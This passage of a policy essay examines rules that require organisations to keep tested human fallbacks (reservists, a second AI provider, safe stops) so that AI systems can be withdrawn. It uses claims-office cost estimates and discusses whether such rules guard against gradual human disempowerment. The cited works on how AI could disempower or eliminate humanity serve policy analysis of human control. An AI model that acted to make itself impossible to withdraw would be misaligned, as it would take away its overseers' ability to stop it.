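Critics will object that the requirement pays people to wait for a failure. The claims office shows how much this depends on who those people are. Suppose the supervisor sets the minimum at 1,200 of the 2,000 daily cases. The office opens 250 days a year, so it handles 500,000 cases annually. Each employee costs £40,000 a year, or about £200 for each day worked. Seven of the 40 staff were absent on the day of the live test. If that is typical, and the office has since fixed the log-ins and brought its staff back to 20 cases a day each, 33 people will decide 660 cases a day.

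To have 60 people at their desks, the office needs 73 on the rota, which is 33 more than it has. Employing the extra 33 full time would cost £1.32 million a year, or £2.64 per case.

The office could instead use employees from elsewhere in the company who once handled claims. If they practise one day a month, including the tests, and each handle only 15 cases a day, the office needs 44 of them. Their practice days cost about £106,000 a year, or 21p per case.

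| | 33 full-time staff | 44 reservists |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | £1.32 million | £106,000 |
| Cost per case handled | £2.64 | £0.21 |
| Cost per extra case decided in a ten-day outage every five years | about £1,220 | about £98 |

The last row shows five years of costs divided by the 5,400 extra cases that people would decide during the outage. Paying £1,220 to avoid a delay makes sense if the delay could leave a family homeless, but not if it only holds up a claim for a cracked phone screen. On these assumptions, the objection holds against a rule that requires dedicated staff for ordinary claims, but not against one that allows reservists.

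Reservists have disadvantages that the table leaves out. Their own departments lose them during an outage, which may be tolerable for ten days but not for six months. The company must also train replacements as they retire. Full-time staff can do useful work between failures, such as checking the AI system's decisions, which would lower their real cost. Managers will always be tempted to shrink such a group. Shelby gives the example of a firm whose AI assistant answers customers while a staffed contact centre stands ready to take over, and considers cuts to the contact centre a greater danger than a failure of the assistant.

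### Mistakes during live tests

If people make more mistakes than the AI system, every live test harms some customers. In the claims office's test, reviewers found that 12% of the staff's decisions were wrong. Under clause 3, people would decide 7,200 cases a year in tests. If the system gets 4% wrong, they would make about 576 more wrong decisions than the system would have made in those cases. That would add about 3% to the nearly 20,000 mistakes the system would make in the rest of the year's cases, but the customers affected would still be harmed.

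The office can prevent most of this harm by having staff decide each case without seeing the system's answer, then comparing the two answers before it writes to the customer. If every case has one right answer, staff and system can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which happens in at most 16% of cases, or 1,152 a year. A senior reviewer can settle these disagreements. The only mistakes left are the reviewer's own and errors that staff and system share. The comparison will also expose some of the system's mistakes that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

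This works less well where a decision takes effect immediately or a missed finding can be fatal. A hospital could test radiologists' accuracy mainly on stored scans with known outcomes. It could then use short live sessions to check staffing and access, with a second reading of each scan before the patient leaves.

The objection also relies on comparing people with an AI system that is working properly. An organisation needs its fallback when the system is unavailable or untrustworthy, and for customers the alternative to a human decision that is right 88% of the time may then be no decision at all.

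### A second AI provider

A second AI provider can handle all 2,000 cases from the first morning without monthly practice. Shelby thinks the most valuable thing a security architect can do for resilience is to design systems so that a firm can replace the model behind them.

But some reasons for withdrawing the first system, such as a court order or a fault in a shared model, also apply to the second. If that is true of one withdrawal in five, at least a fifth of withdrawals leave the organisation without either system, however reliable the second provider is. Shelby's own framework does not account for this, because it puts important services that can switch to another model in the same tier as those that can return to manual work, and recommends the same treatment for both.

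An organisation that can afford only one fallback should probably pay for a second provider if its service can stop for a few weeks without serious harm. The draft, however, covers services that cannot stop for that long without serious harm. A second provider would also let an organisation keep fewer people, as it did for the home insurer under the UK's impact tolerances, and a supervisor could allow for this when setting the minimum.

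### Work that people cannot do by hand

Clause 9 covers services that people cannot take over, such as screening card payments for fraud as they happen. One possible fallback is a reduced service that runs on simple technology. Shelby's example is a bank that has replaced fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. The bank has no fallback if it has scrapped the rules, but it could keep an up-to-date copy and test it. The rules would catch less fraud and block more honest customers, so the bank would also need people to deal with the complaints.

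If even that is impossible, the organisation needs a safe stop, a way to end the activity without causing further harm. A chemical plant can shut down a process in a fixed order, and an air traffic service can keep aircraft on the ground. A safe stop protects people, but it does not make AI use reversible, because the organisation can no longer perform the task.

The supervisor has to consent before an organisation hands work over to AI. Otherwise the organisation could grow until its staff can no longer do the work manually, and only then ask for an exception. The supervisor could publish every exception so the public knows which services nobody could run without AI.

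### Competitors without a fallback

Under a voluntary standard, a firm that pays for a fallback has higher costs than a rival that does not. For the claims office, the difference would be 21p or £2.64 per case. Even supervisors encourage the race to adopt AI. APRA warns that "failing to embrace AI may put businesses at a strategic disadvantage" in the same letter that requires credible fallbacks.

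A licence condition removes most of this disadvantage within one market, provided it also applies to new firms that have always used AI instead of employing people to do the work. These firms would have to hire experienced workers, probably from older companies, which would raise wages for those skills and give people a reason to learn them.

The reply is weaker for services that cross borders easily. An insurer needs a local licence to sell home insurance, but a translation agency can move its work to a country without the continuity requirement. A large buyer can still impose the requirement on a foreign supplier by contract, but a supervisor often has no authority over that supplier.

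Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must pay taxes and social contributions on human labour and follow detailed rules about it, while few equivalent charges or rules apply to AI systems. A fallback requirement would narrow that gap slightly, but the claims office would still save money by automating.

### Whether audited fallbacks would keep people in control

The argument about gradual disempowerment concerns whole societies. A rule about claims staff can address it only if audited fallbacks keep organisations able to withdraw AI, organisations use that ability when they should, and people remain in control of the institutions they share if enough organisations do so.

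The claim about ability has the strongest evidence. Randomly assigned inspections and auditors have changed what firms do, at least for workplace safety and pollution, and airlines keep pilots in practice partly because the pilots have to pass tests. Some such pressure seems necessary. *AI Debris* (2026), which examines what failed AI systems leave behind, notes that organisations often expect their old abilities to return once a system is gone, but they may lack skilled staff, tacit knowledge and confidence in human judgement.

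But no trial has tested a requirement like the draft on AI, and the claim weakens over time. In 2026 the claims office can find people who did the job for years. By 2050 it may have only people who have done it one day a month, and nobody experienced enough to write a reliable answer key for testing them.

The claim that organisations able to stop using an AI system will do so has less support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, yet find stopping increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative. Tested fallbacks and retained expertise make stopping easier. The Pentagon's exemptions for operations with "no viable alternative" fit this reasoning, since they show that the lack of a replacement can delay even a president's order.

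But a lower cost of stopping does not make anyone want to stop. Suppose the claims office's AI system underpays 100,000 customers a year by £50 each. The owners gain £5 million a year from the fault, several times the cost of even the full-time fallback. They could withdraw the system tomorrow, but they prefer to keep it. A good test result might even make this worse if managers treat it as permission to give the system more work.

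In that situation, the fallback requirement helps more when an outsider orders the system withdrawn than when the owners would have to choose to withdraw it. A supervisor or a court will hesitate to order a system shut off if thousands of people would then go without decisions, and can do so more readily if staff have recently shown that they can decide 1,200 cases a day without it. No study appears to have compared what organisations with and without a fallback did after finding a serious fault.

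The evidence does not extend to the claim about society, and parts of the argument count against that claim. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any system failing, so a fallback that people use only after a failure could go unused the whole time.

A reserve rota also keeps people able to work without making their work necessary again. Kulveit and colleagues trace much of people's influence to the need for their work. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, which lets people influence what the economy produces. If all the claims office's staff and reservists went on strike, the AI system would keep deciding cases, and the strike would have little effect until the system failed. The office would also pay far less in wages under the rota than it did when people decided every case.

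According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume that AI progress continues without interruption. This criticism slightly favours fallbacks, because if progress instead brings outages, scandals and reversals, organisations will have more occasions to take work back, and those with practised staff will be able to do so.

Governments could also stop wanting to take control back. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits to have little incentive to represent its citizens. That state would oversee the supervisor who sets the minimum in clause 2, and the supervisor could lower that minimum a little each year without breaking any rule. Publishing every minimum and every test result would make the decline visible, but people would still need enough political power to reverse it.
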